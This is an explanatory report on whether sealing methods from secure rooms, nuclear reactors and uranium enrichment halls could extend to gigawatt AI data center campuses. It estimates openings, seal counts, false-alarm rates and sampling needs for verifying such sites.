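# Whether secure-facility sealing methods can extend to gigawatt AI campuses

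## What does sealing a facility mean, and how is it done in rooms, reactors and enrichment halls?

Sealing a facility means closing it along a chosen boundary, so that people, goods and materials can cross only at known points, and controlling or recording what crosses there. Governments developed the methods for three kinds of place: rooms where officials handle classified intelligence, nuclear reactors, and halls where centrifuges enrich uranium. The largest AI sites are quite different, since a single campus can draw a gigawatt of electricity or more and its buildings spread over square kilometres. There are two reasons someone might want to seal one. The owner has secrets to protect from thieves and foreign intelligence services, above all its trained models. And if governments or companies agree on limits to AI development, the other parties will want evidence that the owner is complying.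 It is unclear which existing methods would work on a campus, which would fail at that size, what the work would cost, and whether sealing a smaller area inside the campus would avoid these problems.

The computers on such a campus stand in racks inside data halls, which are large rooms in the campus buildings. The external plant around the halls consists of the chillers and pumps that carry heat away and the generators, transformers and substations that supply electricity. Some companies own and run a whole site. In a colocation data center, the owner rents space, power and cooling to one or more tenants, who bring their own computers.

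### Seals, containment and surveillance

Inspectors use "seal" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where sealing a building means shutting it. To them, a seal is a device or closure that shows afterwards whether somebody opened something, but does not stop them from opening it. A thin wire that nobody can remove without leaving a trace therefore counts as a seal, unlike a padlock. Containment means the walls, enclosures and closures that slow people down by limiting how things can enter or leave a space. Surveillance means the cameras and sensors that record what happens between inspections.

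The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, uses all three together. Its guide for designers of enrichment plants describes containment as structure that makes undetected access difficult, and seals as the devices that secure the penetrations in that structure. An inspector can accept a wall that somebody could break through, provided the hole would show. The agency's glossary, as quoted in a document from the reactor vendor GE Vernova, lists doors, vessel lids and water surfaces among the penetrations that need a seal or a camera. A water surface counts because a crane can lift fuel out of a storage pool through it.

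Any sealing scheme starts with a boundary, a closed surface such as a fence, a building shell or the walls of one room. It then needs a list of every place where people, goods, air, water, power or data cross that surface. The list must be complete because a person could bypass a locked front door through a wide enough air duct.

### Keeping outsiders out, and checking the owner

A facility's operator may want a sealed boundary to keep outsiders away from its secrets. A verifier is an outside party that checks whether the operator complies with an agreement, without taking the operator's word for it. It wants the boundary to guard against the operator itself, which might move something in or out unseen or use the facility for something it has not declared.

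Security methods built for the operator do not automatically help the verifier, because the operator controls them. It hires the guards, issues the badges, owns the cameras and keeps the logs. If it opens its own wall, the alarm goes to its own guards. These methods can therefore protect very well against spies but be worthless as evidence to a foreign inspector.

The IAEA lists false reports of the operator's measurements, badly calibrated instruments and tampering with IAEA equipment among the things that could help an operator misuse an enrichment plant. Inspectors therefore put their cameras in enclosures that reveal tampering. Where they rely on the operator's scales, they check the calibration independently, for instance with check weights that they keep under seal. A verifier generally needs to collect its own evidence, or at least test the operator's evidence independently.

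The verifier's tools suit the operator's problem just as poorly. A seal does not stop a thief, and months may pass before an inspector looks at it. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012), a guide from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, quotes the agency's objective as the "timely detection" of diversion, together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. The delay is tolerable for uranium because somebody who diverts low-enriched uranium still has to enrich it further and build a weapon, so an alarm that comes weeks late can still be in time. But a thief who copies the files of a trained AI model can use them the same day. SL5, a proposed standard for the strongest protection of such files, therefore aims to prevent theft, which is the operator's problem.

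The two purposes can also conflict. To the operator, an inspector is another outsider, and a camera that reassures the inspector may record what the operator wants to hide. Laughter and colleagues warn plant designers that the inspectors will be foreign nationals, and that the design has to allow for escorts, training and the protection of sensitive information. Treaties reflect the same conflict. A protocol with the IAEA, published by the UK government (2024), requires the agency to respect physical protection and other security provisions, and to take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets.

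A hall with one door is easier to guard and to inspect, and both parties benefit from accurate building plans. But any claim that a site is "secure" needs to specify whom it is secure against.

### The secure room

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a US room or building officially approved to hold the most restricted intelligence material. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually known as ICD 705, put all US intelligence agencies under the same physical and technical requirements, partly so that one agency can use another's rooms. The details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). Most SCIFs are single rooms or suites of roughly tens to hundreds of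 square metres, though larger ones exist.

Securing a room starts before construction, because anything a builder hides in a wall stays there after the secrets arrive. A site security manager writes a construction security plan. An accrediting official, who will later decide whether the room may hold secrets, approves the plan before the agency awards a building contract, and also approves the design. Inside the United States, the builders should be American companies employing US citizens, or at least permanent residents and others with protected status. The official has to arrange extra precautions for anyone else. Controls at the building site can include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. The manager inspects the work periodically and has three business days to report a violation of the plan.

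The builders then construct the shell, which is continuous on all six sides. Floors and ceilings have to meet the same standard as walls, and the walls are finished and painted from the true floor to the true ceiling, including the part that a suspended ceiling would hide. The suggested standard wall has three layers of gypsum board, each five-eighths of an inch (16 mm) thick, on metal or wooden studs, with sound-deadening fill between the studs and sealant along the top and bottom. The specification uses the term "open storage" for leaving material out when the room is empty. If a room is used this way and no other layer of security surrounds it, the builders add expanded metal or plywood to the wall. Only a vault requires eight inches (20 cm) of reinforced concrete, or steel plate where concrete is impossible.

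Most of the detail concerns the openings:

- A SCIF has exactly one primary door, with a combination lock and an access control device. Secondary doors need the official's approval. An emergency exit has no hardware on the outside and stays under alarm day and night.
- Designers should avoid windows, especially on the ground floor, and any window they do include must not open.
- Electricity should enter at a single point. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building should not pass through the room at all, unless the official approves a remedy.
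- Any duct opening larger than 96 square inches, about the area of a sheet of A4 paper, needs welded bars or a grille, except where it measures less than six inches in one direction. The duct also needs a hatch through which somebody can look at the bars.
- Metal pipes may need an insulating break or grounding, so that they do not carry stray electronic signals out of the room.

A determined burglar could still get through gypsum board fairly quickly, but the wall only has to hold until the guards arrive. If staff lock everything in approved safes when they leave, the guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm. With open storage they have five, or 15 if the room has what the specification calls security in depth, meaning an outer layer such as a fenced compound with controlled gates or a building with its own access controls and alarms. The requirements for certain SCIFs abroad match the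 two times directly, pairing a perimeter that resists forced entry for five minutes with a five-minute response. Guards have farther to travel on a large site, so a wall that works around one room does not work around a much longer perimeter unless the operator adds guard posts or builds something stronger than gypsum.

Accreditation is the last step. The accrediting official can accept a non-standard solution if it protects at least as well as the standard. An agency needs a waiver even to exceed the standard, presumably because a room with extra demands is harder for other agencies to share. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICS 705-2*, a SCIF that has lost its accreditation can regain it once by its original standards, after a document review and an inspection, if less than a year has passed and the room has stayed controlled at the Secret level.

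The SCIF therefore suits an operator with loyal staff. The official, the guards and the people who work in the room are all on the same side, and anyone with the right clearance can come and go every day. A rival government would learn very little from knowing that the room had passed its inspection.

### The power reactor

Reactor inspection is the purest example of sealing for a verifier and also the easiest case, largely because of the fuel's form. A large pressurized water reactor, the most common type, holds roughly 150 to 250 fuel assemblies in its core. Each is a bundle of rods about four metres long, and the core sits inside a steel vessel in a building about 40 to 50 metres across. The assemblies are few, large and heavy, and the operator has no everyday reason to take one apart.

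Inspectors begin with the building, because a seal on a door is useful only if they know there is no other door, and they need to check that before the concrete sets. The IAEA's guide for reactor designers describes how inspectors can visit during construction to photograph the forms before builders pour concrete into them, and later walk through the plant with detailed plans, looking for features the drawings do not show. They also list the equipment the reactor could not run without.

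Next, the inspectors count the fuel. The IAEA classes a power reactor as an "item" facility, meaning that its nuclear material is held in discrete objects not designed to be opened. Once a year, generally while the reactor is shut down, inspectors compare the objects present with the operator's records. They count fuel assemblies, read identification numbers and take radiation measurements, often on a random sample. Used assemblies are too radioactive to approach and are kept under water, where they glow. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes viewing devices that detect the ultraviolet part of this glow, which is brightest right beside the fuel rods. With these devices, an inspector looking straight down can tell a used assembly from an object that is not fuel. If the count doesn't match the records, the inspectors mostly recheck the paperwork, because measurement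 error is hardly an issue when they are counting whole assemblies.

Once the operator has refuelled the reactor and put the lid back on, inspectors place seals on the closed reactor. While the seals stay intact, the last count of the fuel remains valid, and inspectors do not have to measure everything again on the next visit. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. It works only if someone counted the fuel properly before the lid was closed.

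Inspectors use several kinds of seal. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes a single-use seal as the main one, with about 20,000 used each year. Another type, COBRA, uses a fibre-optic cable and can be checked on the spot. An IAEA brochure explains that closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shining through the cable forms a pattern unique to that seal. An inspector photographs the pattern at installation and compares it with a new photograph at each later visit. Inspectors can query electronic seals remotely, and these seals are linked to the video system, so the record of an opening includes pictures.

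A reactor still has to be opened, typically every year or two, so the operator can replace part of the fuel. Refuelling can take weeks, and IAEA inspectors do not stay on site throughout. The IAEA explains that cameras and radiation detectors record the operation instead, and that inspectors either receive the data over a secure link or review them at their next visit. In an older account of its surveillance equipment, the IAEA said that an optical record showed when the refuelling machine or a transport cask moved, but not exactly how many fuel elements were involved, so the agency combined surveillance with other techniques. Inspectors count the fuel afterwards to check whether any is missing.

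If a maintenance crew breaks a seal by accident, the result is a false alarm, a sign of tampering where none took place. It destroys continuity of knowledge just as a real diversion would, so inspectors have to count or measure again. At a reactor this is only a nuisance, because the objects are large and their number is manageable. A false alarm is more disruptive the longer the recount takes, which is a reason to worry about any facility with many small, valuable parts.

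### The cascade hall

An enrichment plant feeds uranium hexafluoride gas through centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Each machine separates only a little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, housed in a room called a cascade hall. A commercial hall covers thousands of square metres, sometimes tens of thousands, and holds thousands of machines in near-identical rows. Safeguards analysts have used a reference plant design with eight units of ten cascades each.

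Enrichment halls are harder to seal than reactors for three reasons. The material is a gas, so it cannot be counted. The equipment that makes fuel for power stations could also make highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235). The centrifuge design is also secret, both for commercial reasons and because a state that learned it could build its own plant, so inspectors must not look too closely at the centrifuges.

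Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found that disagreements, particularly over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, had delayed a common approach to safeguarding centrifuge enrichment plants for more than a decade. In November 1980, six holders of the technology joined the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. According to Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years of study. This allows inspectors to enter the cascade area without advance warning, but only seldom. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* dates the conclusion to 4 February 1983 and lists minimizing the risk of revealing sensitive information among the approach's merits.

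The resulting practice combines a declared layout, checks on whatever enters and leaves, and surprise visits.

The first step is to record the layout. The state sends the IAEA design information at least 180 days before construction starts, and an as-built version at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives. When the operator first builds a cascade, someone photographs it and the photographs stay on site, so inspectors can compare the hall with them years later without any picture of a centrifuge leaving the plant.

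Outside the hall, at the stations where gas cylinders connect to the process, inspectors can do ordinary accounting by identifying, weighing and sampling cylinders. They put seals on cylinders, storage rooms and their own instruments, and use cameras to cover the time between visits. The IAEA aims to have all of the plant's receipts and shipments available for checking and to verify at least 20 per cent of the flow, chosen at random. Much of the check's effectiveness comes from the random selection, because an operator who does not know which cylinders the inspectors will pick has to declare all of them accurately.

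The operator must let inspectors into the hall itself within two hours of notice. The inspectors follow an agreed route and compare what they see with the photographs. They look for changed piping, extra pipes leaving the area, and places where gas could be fed in or drawn off. They wipe surfaces to collect particles for laboratory analysis. They also measure the gas through the wall of the product pipe. Laughter and colleagues describe this as typically a go/no-go test, which shows whether the enrichment is below 20 per cent. The verifier needs only that result, so the operator keeps the exact figure to itself. The operator can also hide sensitive equipment along the route with curtains and covers, and blank displays from a central point.

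The arrangement works, as far as it does, because a cheating operator would struggle to hide the evidence in two hours. Pipework is slow to change, and traces of the gas linger on surfaces. A cascade re-piped for weapons material would probably still look wrong when the inspectors walked in. In a data hall, by contrast, an operator can stop one job and start another in seconds, and the racks look the same as before. Inspectors on a similar visit could establish which machines are there and how the cables run, but very little about what the machines were computing that morning.

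Laughter and colleagues also advise designers to minimize entrances and exits to processing areas, avoid pipes that inspectors cannot reach or see, avoid portable equipment, and keep the space uncluttered. A pipe that must run through a closed space should be continuous and have no valves there, and it should sit behind an access panel that can be sealed and that signals when it is removed. For the areas where cylinders connect to the process, they suggest alarms and seals on every entrance except the main one. They also suggest that the operator could photograph items at random as they pass through a central portal, and that the inspector could then review the pictures with site staff present. Much of this would transfer easily to a data hall, at least in principle.

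The agency acknowledges weaknesses in the 1983 model. Experts have since proposed or added other measures, and the trend has been away from relying on any one closed door. Swipe sampling inside cascade halls began in 1996. Under a newer scheme, the operator posts declarations to an electronic "mailbox" before it knows when the next inspection will come, and inspectors arrive at short notice to check a sample of them. Some plants also have instruments that monitor enrichment continuously.

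Of the three cases, enrichment halls are the most like a sealed AI campus because they combine long rows of costly machines, a design the owner wants to protect, and an operator who might be cheating. Their sealing also relies the least on literal seals.

### The conditions that make sealing work

These arrangements rely on five conditions: the boundary has few openings, the contents rarely change, there is rarely a legitimate reason to open the facility, the contents are countable items, and one operator is responsible for the whole site. Light water reactors meet all five. Rooms and enrichment halls each miss some and have to compensate with other measures.

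| Condition | SCIF | Light water reactor | Cascade hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few openings | Yes: one main door, few ducts and cables | Yes: doors, vessel lid, pool surface | Yes, if the designers planned for it |
| Contents rarely change | No: people and papers move daily | Yes, between refuellings | Machines and pipes yes, gas no |
| Legitimate opening is rare | No | Yes: every year or two | Partly: the gas flows constantly |
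| Countable items | Only for some documents | Yes: fuel assemblies | Cylinders yes, gas no |
| One responsible operator | Usually | Yes | Yes |

The number of openings matters because each one needs a seal, a guard or a camera, and someone to check it. In 2021 the IAEA verified about 27,900 seals, with more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under its safeguards and a core group of about 275 inspectors. That is about 21 seals per location and 100 per inspector over the year, though some sites have far more seals than others. A single very large data center site with thousands of racks could plausibly need as many seals as the IAEA verifies worldwide in a year.

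An old photograph or count of a facility's contents is still evidence if the contents haven't changed. The IAEA asks enrichment operators for a well-defined process that tracks any physical change to the plant, and states must report planned modifications as soon as they decide on them. This is workable where changes are occasional projects. SCIF managers deal with physical changes on a smaller scale when they renovate, and they put up barriers between the construction workers and the people still handling secrets.

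Some facilities have to be opened often for legitimate reasons, which is a different problem from contents that change. Most reactors shut down to refuel, but the Canadian CANDU design takes new fuel while it runs, so it never stays closed for long. Whitlock reports in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences* that, from the late 1970s on, the IAEA used Canadian research support to develop monitors that detect fuel leaving the core and counters for the fuel bundles, and that these became part of the standard plant design. A facility that opens constantly can therefore still be inspected, but the verifier has to replace the seal with an instrument that recognizes and counts what goes through, and someone has to invent that instrument for the particular object. SCIFs also have a front door that opens often, and they handle it by vetting everyone who uses it, which doesn't help a verifier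 who distrusts the people doing the vetting.

When a facility holds countable items, an inspector can resolve a doubt by recounting them. Operators can split, combine or change the form of loose or gaseous material, and the IAEA generally inspects plants that handle it more intensively. Chips, servers and racks are all discrete objects, so an AI campus may be easier to check than an enrichment plant in this respect, but it is unclear whether anyone could recount them after a false alarm.

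The nuclear field mostly takes the last condition for granted, since the operator is ultimately responsible for safeguards inside its facility. The SCIF rules, written for rooms that are often in someone else's building, are more explicit. If a SCIF relies on a building's access controls as an outer layer, the SCIF's owner must either manage those controls or have a formal agreement with whoever does. When an agency wants to also use another programme's secure facility as a SCIF, the stricter of the two sets of requirements applies to the whole facility. The occupants can set up controlled rooms inside it but may not divide it in any other way, and a facility that needs further protections is unsuitable for sharing.

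## How many openings does a gigawatt campus have, and can they all be checked?

The usual measure of an AI data center's size is its IT power, the power available to the computers alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies these sites using satellite images and permits, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first at 1,246 MW. Amazon's New Carlisle campus is second at 1,037 MW, and Stargate Abilene in Texas, where Oracle runs computers for OpenAI, is third at 824 MW. Cooling and other overhead typically add 20 to 50 per cent, so Abilene can reach a gigawatt only if overhead is included.

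Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes a larger campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with ten buildings on 4.9 square kilometres and a planned total power of 2 GW. Another, in New Mexico, should reach 2.2 GW with only four large buildings, so a site's power is a poor guide to how many buildings would need sealing.

A single entry in such a ranking may not sit inside a single fence. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, with 10 km as a rule of thumb. Meta's Prometheus, fourth on the list, has several sites, at least one of which neighbours Amazon and Microsoft data centers. Sealing one of these data centers may therefore require several boundaries.

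### Fence or walls

The Abilene campus is unusually well documented. Epoch AI traced the cleared land on satellite images and measured about 3.5 square kilometres, which agrees with the 875 acres that CoStar News (2025) reported. Eight computer buildings stand on it. A state filing for one of them, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024), lists four data halls and an office in a shell of 484,960 square feet, or about 45,000 square metres. Eight shells of that size would cover 0.36 square kilometres, about a tenth of the land.

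Sealing only the buildings instead of the whole site leaves out nine-tenths of the area but hardly shortens the line to guard. If the site were a square, each side would be 1.87 km and the fence 7.5 km. A square building of 45,000 square metres has 212-metre sides and 849 metres of outer wall, so eight of them have 6.8 km of wall, 9 per cent less than the fence.

This is because small shapes have a lot of edge for their area. When n equal square buildings cover a share c of a square site, the walls are √(nc) times as long as the fence. Abilene has eight buildings covering 10.3% of the site, so the ratio is √(8 × 0.103), or 0.91. If the developer had split the same floor area among ten buildings, the walls would be slightly longer than the fence. By contrast, Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, has one main building of 0.07 square kilometres on 0.39 square kilometres of land, so moving the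 boundary from fence to wall shortens it from 2.5 km to 1.1 km.

These figures are all low, because a square has the shortest perimeter of any rectangle with the same area. If the Abilene buildings are three times as long as they are wide, they have 7.8 km of wall. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana covers about 11 square kilometres. A square of that area would need 13 km of fence, but the construction company describes the site as five miles by one, which would need about 19 km.

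A fence can be open to the sky, but a sealed building must also be closed on top. If their walls are 10 metres high, the eight Abilene buildings have about 68,000 square metres of wall and 360,000 of roof, so most of the surface an inspector would have to examine is roof.

The campus is also still growing, so any map of its boundary would go out of date within months. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a ninth building of 738,382 square feet, about 50% larger than each of the first eight, with completion planned for April 2027. The Texas Tribune reported that the developers also want to add 41 gas turbines to the 10 they have built, and 18 diesel generators to the existing 62.

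### Counting the openings in one building

The state filings list floor areas but not the number of doors, so any total for openings is an estimate. Safety rules and physics can support part of that estimate, and the rest is assumption.

The number of fire exits depends on how far people may walk to reach one, which American building codes usually cap at 250 or 300 feet (76 or 91 metres) in a sprinklered building of this type. If an Abilene building is three times as long as it is wide, it measures about 123 by 368 metres, and somebody in the middle is 61 metres from the nearest long wall. That leaves 15 or 30 metres to walk along the wall, so the exits can be at most 30 or 60 metres apart, and the two long sides need between 13 and 25 of them. Designers could reduce this number with protected corridors inside the building, but not to one or two.

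The number of power feeders entering each building depends on where the transformers stand. Abilene's 824 MW is about 103 MW per building. At medium voltage, six 20 MW feeders would carry that load, or 12 with a full set of spares. If 2.5 MW transformers stand outside the wall, as they often do at data centers, at least 42 separate sets of cables have to pass through it. TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit*, a draft from the Texas environmental regulator, lists 62 emergency generators on the campus, or about eight per building, which could add eight more feeders. The generators' ratings add up to only about 170 MW, a fraction of what the campus draws, so they are little help in estimating the number of main feeders.

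The number of cooling pipes can be estimated from the heat they must remove. Water that warms by 10 °C as it passes through a building has to flow at about 2.5 cubic metres per second to carry away 103 MW. A pipe 60 cm across carries roughly 0.7 cubic metres per second at a reasonable speed, so the building needs at least four pipes in and four out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes rows of air-cooled chillers outside the Abilene buildings. If each chiller removes 2 MW and has its own two pipes through the wall, the total rises to 104 pipes.

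| Kind of opening | Basis | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and visitor doors | Assumption | 2 | 6 |
| Fire exits | Walking distance, building three times as long as wide | 13 | 25 |
| Loading docks | Assumption: one or two per data hall | 4 | 8 |
| Air intakes and exhausts | Assumption: 3 to 10 for each hall and the office | 15 | 50 |
| Roof hatches | Assumption | 2 | 8 |
| Cooling water pipes | Heat load | 8 | 104 |
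| Other water pipes and roof drains | Assumption: a drain per 1,000 square metres of roof, with or without an overflow drain beside it | 50 | 100 |
| Power feeders | Electrical load and generator permit | 12 | 50 |
| Fibre and control-cable ducts | Assumption | 10 | 60 |
| **One building** | Sum | **116** | **411** |
| **Eight buildings** | Sum × 8 | **about 900** | **about 3,300** |

The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but probably not by a factor of ten. Even the low figure is far more than a secure room has, with its one main door. The fence has many fewer openings, perhaps a few dozen gates, power lines, culverts, fibre routes and gas and water pipes, but all the campus traffic goes through them. Moving the boundary inwards from the fence therefore keeps its length about the same and multiplies the openings, but leaves a much smaller and quieter space to watch.

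Which openings matter depends on the threat. If an operator might be moving racks of computers in or out, a verifier would worry about the openings a person could fit through. These include the doors, docks and hatches, and probably many of the air ducts, which makes roughly 36 to 97 openings per building, or 290 to 780 on the campus. Roof drains are too small to matter here. A thief who wants a trained model, however, only needs a way to get data out, and a single fibre is more useful for that than a loading dock.

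Few of the openings can take an inspector's seal. Fire exits and roof hatches can, because almost nobody uses them, and a dock door can between deliveries. Staff doors can't, because they are opened all day. Air, water, power and data have to keep flowing, so their openings need bars, meters or filters, and a seal can only protect that equipment.

Developers repeat their designs, which makes the openings easier to list. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for a data center in Armstrong County, Texas, gives an area of 484,954 square feet, within six square feet of that of each Abilene shell. An inspector who has mapped one building properly would know where to look in the others, but would still have to visit each one, since a cheating operator would add an extra duct to a building the inspector skipped.

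### False alarms grow with the number of seals

If a verifier checks N seals, and each untampered seal has a probability f of looking broken, the expected number of false alarms per round is N × f. With 10,000 seals and an f of 0.1 per cent, that is ten false alarms.

Abilene could realistically need 10,000 seals if the verifier seals the computer racks as well as the openings. The developer says each building has 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 700 racks per building and 5,600 on the campus. One seal for each rack and each opening comes to between 6,500 and 8,900, before counting the racks that hold network equipment and storage. Inspectors verified just over 17,000 passive seals, the kind without electronics, worldwide in 2021, according to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*.

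With ten false alarms expected per round, the chance of a round with none is about 1 in 22,000. For 95% of rounds to have none, the false-alarm rate would have to be around one in 200,000 per seal.

Real devices fall far short of that. The clearest measurements come from shipping containers. In the mid-2000s General Electric's security business made an electronic device that recorded when somebody opened a container's door from its position inside. According to FreightWaves' *Smart box tests show low false alarm rates; other problems crop up*, testers at Johns Hopkins University, working for US customs, found false alarms on 3 of 1,000 containers (0.3 per cent), within the US government's limit of 1 per cent. The rate had been 5 per cent a year earlier, and industry sources had put it as high as 40 per cent before General Electric took over the product. These results come from the manufacturer's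 manager, who also said that another 4 per cent of the devices had trouble with their clocks and 1.7 per cent had other faults.

At those rates, 10,000 seals would produce 30 false alarms per round, plus 570 devices whose records nobody could fully rely on. A seal that sits still in a data hall should do better than one on a container that is handled by cranes and shipped across an ocean, though technicians carrying tools and cables past it every week might still disturb it.

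Customs officials turned against the device even though it met the official limit. FreightWaves' *DHS presses forward on container security device* reports that their main complaint was false alarms, which made officers spend time checking intact boxes. A false-alarm rate that sounds excellent for one box was apparently too high for a service that handles very many. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that DHS had spent about $60 million on container security technology from 2004 through 2009 without developing performance standards for it.

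Simple metal seals have problems too. In *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, Weichselbraun describes learning to tie the knot inside a seal alongside new inspectors when she was an IAEA intern. The agency has an error code for badly tied knots, and some seals come back from the field damaged by weather or accidents. A seal contains only about $3 of metal but costs up to $40 in total, mostly because of handling. Technicians usually need three days to photograph and register a case of 500 new seals, so 10,000 would take one technician about 60 working days, not counting the time inspectors need to attach them.

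A broken seal is also weak evidence on its own. ESARDA (2021), the European association for research on nuclear inspections, interprets the legal texts to mean that seals and cameras detect anomalies while inspectors are away, rather than diversions of material. Someone then has to investigate. Suppose a campus produces ten false alarms per round and a real breach occurs once in a hundred rounds. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Inspectors who have cleared several hundred accidents in a row will be tempted to clear the next one quickly, and an operator who wants to cheat can break a seal and claim an electrician did it by accident.

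Fence sensors raise the same difficulty more often. Engineers distinguish false alarms, caused by noise inside the equipment, from nuisance alarms, caused by things like animals and weather, though a verifier would count both as false alarms. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide from the US nuclear regulator, sets a design goal of at most one of each per zone per day. For common types of sensor, a zone is no more than about 100 metres long. Abilene's 7.5 km of fence would therefore have about 75 zones, and a system that only just met the goal could produce 150 alarms a day, or about one every ten minutes. The UFGS, a US military guide specification, is much stricter about equipment noise. Its default limit is one false alarm per zone in 30 days, which would mean two or three a day at Abilene, plus any nuisance alarms. Both figures are design targets, not measurements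 of real fences. The NRC draft advises sites to collect data for a year after installation, because nuisance alarms depend heavily on location.

Guards can handle alarms at this rate because each one takes little time to resolve. The draft calls for video that appears as soon as the sensor trips, and recordings of the moments before and after, so someone can see the deer before it leaves the frame. When an inspector finds a seal broken three months later, there is no such footage unless a camera was pointed at it.

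### Sampling works for widespread cheating

An inspector who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a share p of the items show signs of cheating, and a check always reveals them. One random item looks clean with probability 1 − p, and n random items all look clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one item that shows signs of cheating is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

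If 1 per cent of the seals are compromised, checking 299 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This calculation doesn't use the total number of seals, so 299 checks are enough for a site with 10,000 seals or a million. A large site therefore needs fewer checks per seal than a small one.

The advantage disappears when only a few items are bad. If exactly one seal out of 10,000 is broken, an inspector who checks n different seals finds it with probability n/10,000. A 95 per cent chance of finding it requires 9,500 checks, which is almost as much work as checking every seal.

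| Broken seals among 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | about 7,760 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 100 | about 290 |

(The last row is slightly below 299 because the inspector never checks the same seal twice.)

Nuclear inspectors can rely on samples partly because a weapon takes a substantial amount of material, so a cheating state has to falsify many items or make a large change to a few. Checking only a sample of a campus's openings is close to worthless against theft, because a thief may need just one opening, used once, to take a model's files.

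Hiding computing power from a verifier seems closer to the nuclear case. At Abilene, 1 per cent of the chips would be about 4,000, or 56 racks. If that many racks were missing and the verifier had a list of those that should be there, fewer than 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. But all 56 racks could leave through the same loading dock over a few nights. A verifier who samples seals on doors could easily miss this, because only one opening would be involved. It makes more sense to sample the racks and watch the docks all the time.

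The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict the sample and that every check works. If a check recognises a broken seal only half the time, the inspector needs 598 checks instead of 299 at p = 1 per cent. If only one seal is broken, even a complete round has only a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Nobody really knows how reliable the checks are. Weichselbraun reports that the IAEA's technicians consider their metal seal robust because nobody has defeated it in more than forty years, but also quotes a seals expert's objection that a successful defeat is one that nobody detects.

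### Cameras, alarms and repeated rounds

The natural reply is that no sensible scheme depends on one round of seal checks. A breach also has to get past cameras, door alarms and the next round of inspections. If these have independent chances d₁, d₂ and so on of detecting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)… and this grows quickly. Take a round that checks a tenth of the seals, a camera review that notices half of all intrusions, and a door alarm that works 80 per cent of the time. None of them is very good, but together they reach 91 per cent. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

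Repeated checks help in the same way. A verifier who checks a fresh random tenth of the seals every month has a 72 per cent chance of finding one broken seal within a year, and the chance passes 95 per cent after 29 months. This works only if the seal stays broken, and an operator who can make a convincing copy will replace it the same night. Detection after two years is also too late to stop a theft.

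Cameras and door alarms on a campus may share a power supply, a network and a control room, so their failures may not be independent. If one insider can switch off all of them, multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates the chance that they all fail together. The NRC draft recommends combining sensors that work in different ways, so that an intruder has to defeat two methods at once, and monitoring the signal lines for tampering, including the replay of earlier recordings. This advice is sound, but it was written for sites whose owners want the alarms to work. A verifier can't assume that about the operator it is checking, who normally owns all of this equipment.

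Adding a second sensor can increase detection or reduce false alarms, but neither of the two simplest rules for combining sensors does both. Suppose two independent sensors each detect 90 per cent of intrusions and each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given period. If either sensor can raise the alarm, detection rises to 99 per cent, but the chance of a false alarm rises to about 2 per cent. If both must agree, the chance of a false alarm drops to 0.01 per cent, but detection drops to 81 per cent.

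A camera avoids part of this trade-off if it is used to explain alarms rather than raise them. If a seal on a fire exit registers an opening at 03:12 and the recording shows a technician with a ladder touching the door and walking on, the verifier can close the case without recounting what is in the hall. This requires a camera on every sealed door and recordings that the operator can't alter. Covering the 290 to 780 openings that a person could fit through would be a large but not unreasonable installation.

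A verifier can read electronic seals remotely, so it could check all 10,000 every day instead of a sample, and would detect one broken seal as reliably as a hundred. The main work would then be resolving alarms. If a full set of seals produced 30 false alarms a month, which is the container device's rate if a month counts as one round, a resident team would have about one a day to explain. That seems manageable with good recordings. Without them, the team might have to recount the contents of a data hall after each alarm, and a hall at Abilene holds about 12,500 chips.

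## Can the cooling plant and the substations stay outside the seal?

Many openings in a campus building exist only because the computers need electricity and give off heat. At Abilene, the cooling plant and substations stand outdoors, on the nine-tenths of the site that the buildings do not cover. The seal can enclose this equipment, or it can run between the equipment and the halls, with the connecting pipes and cables passing through it.

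### How heat leaves the hall

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the power of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at more than 100 kW. The rack is a little over two metres tall and takes up half a square metre of floor. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10 kW, and large fans and air conditioners can remove that much heat. At ten times that power, air can't carry the heat away well enough, so engineers use liquid.

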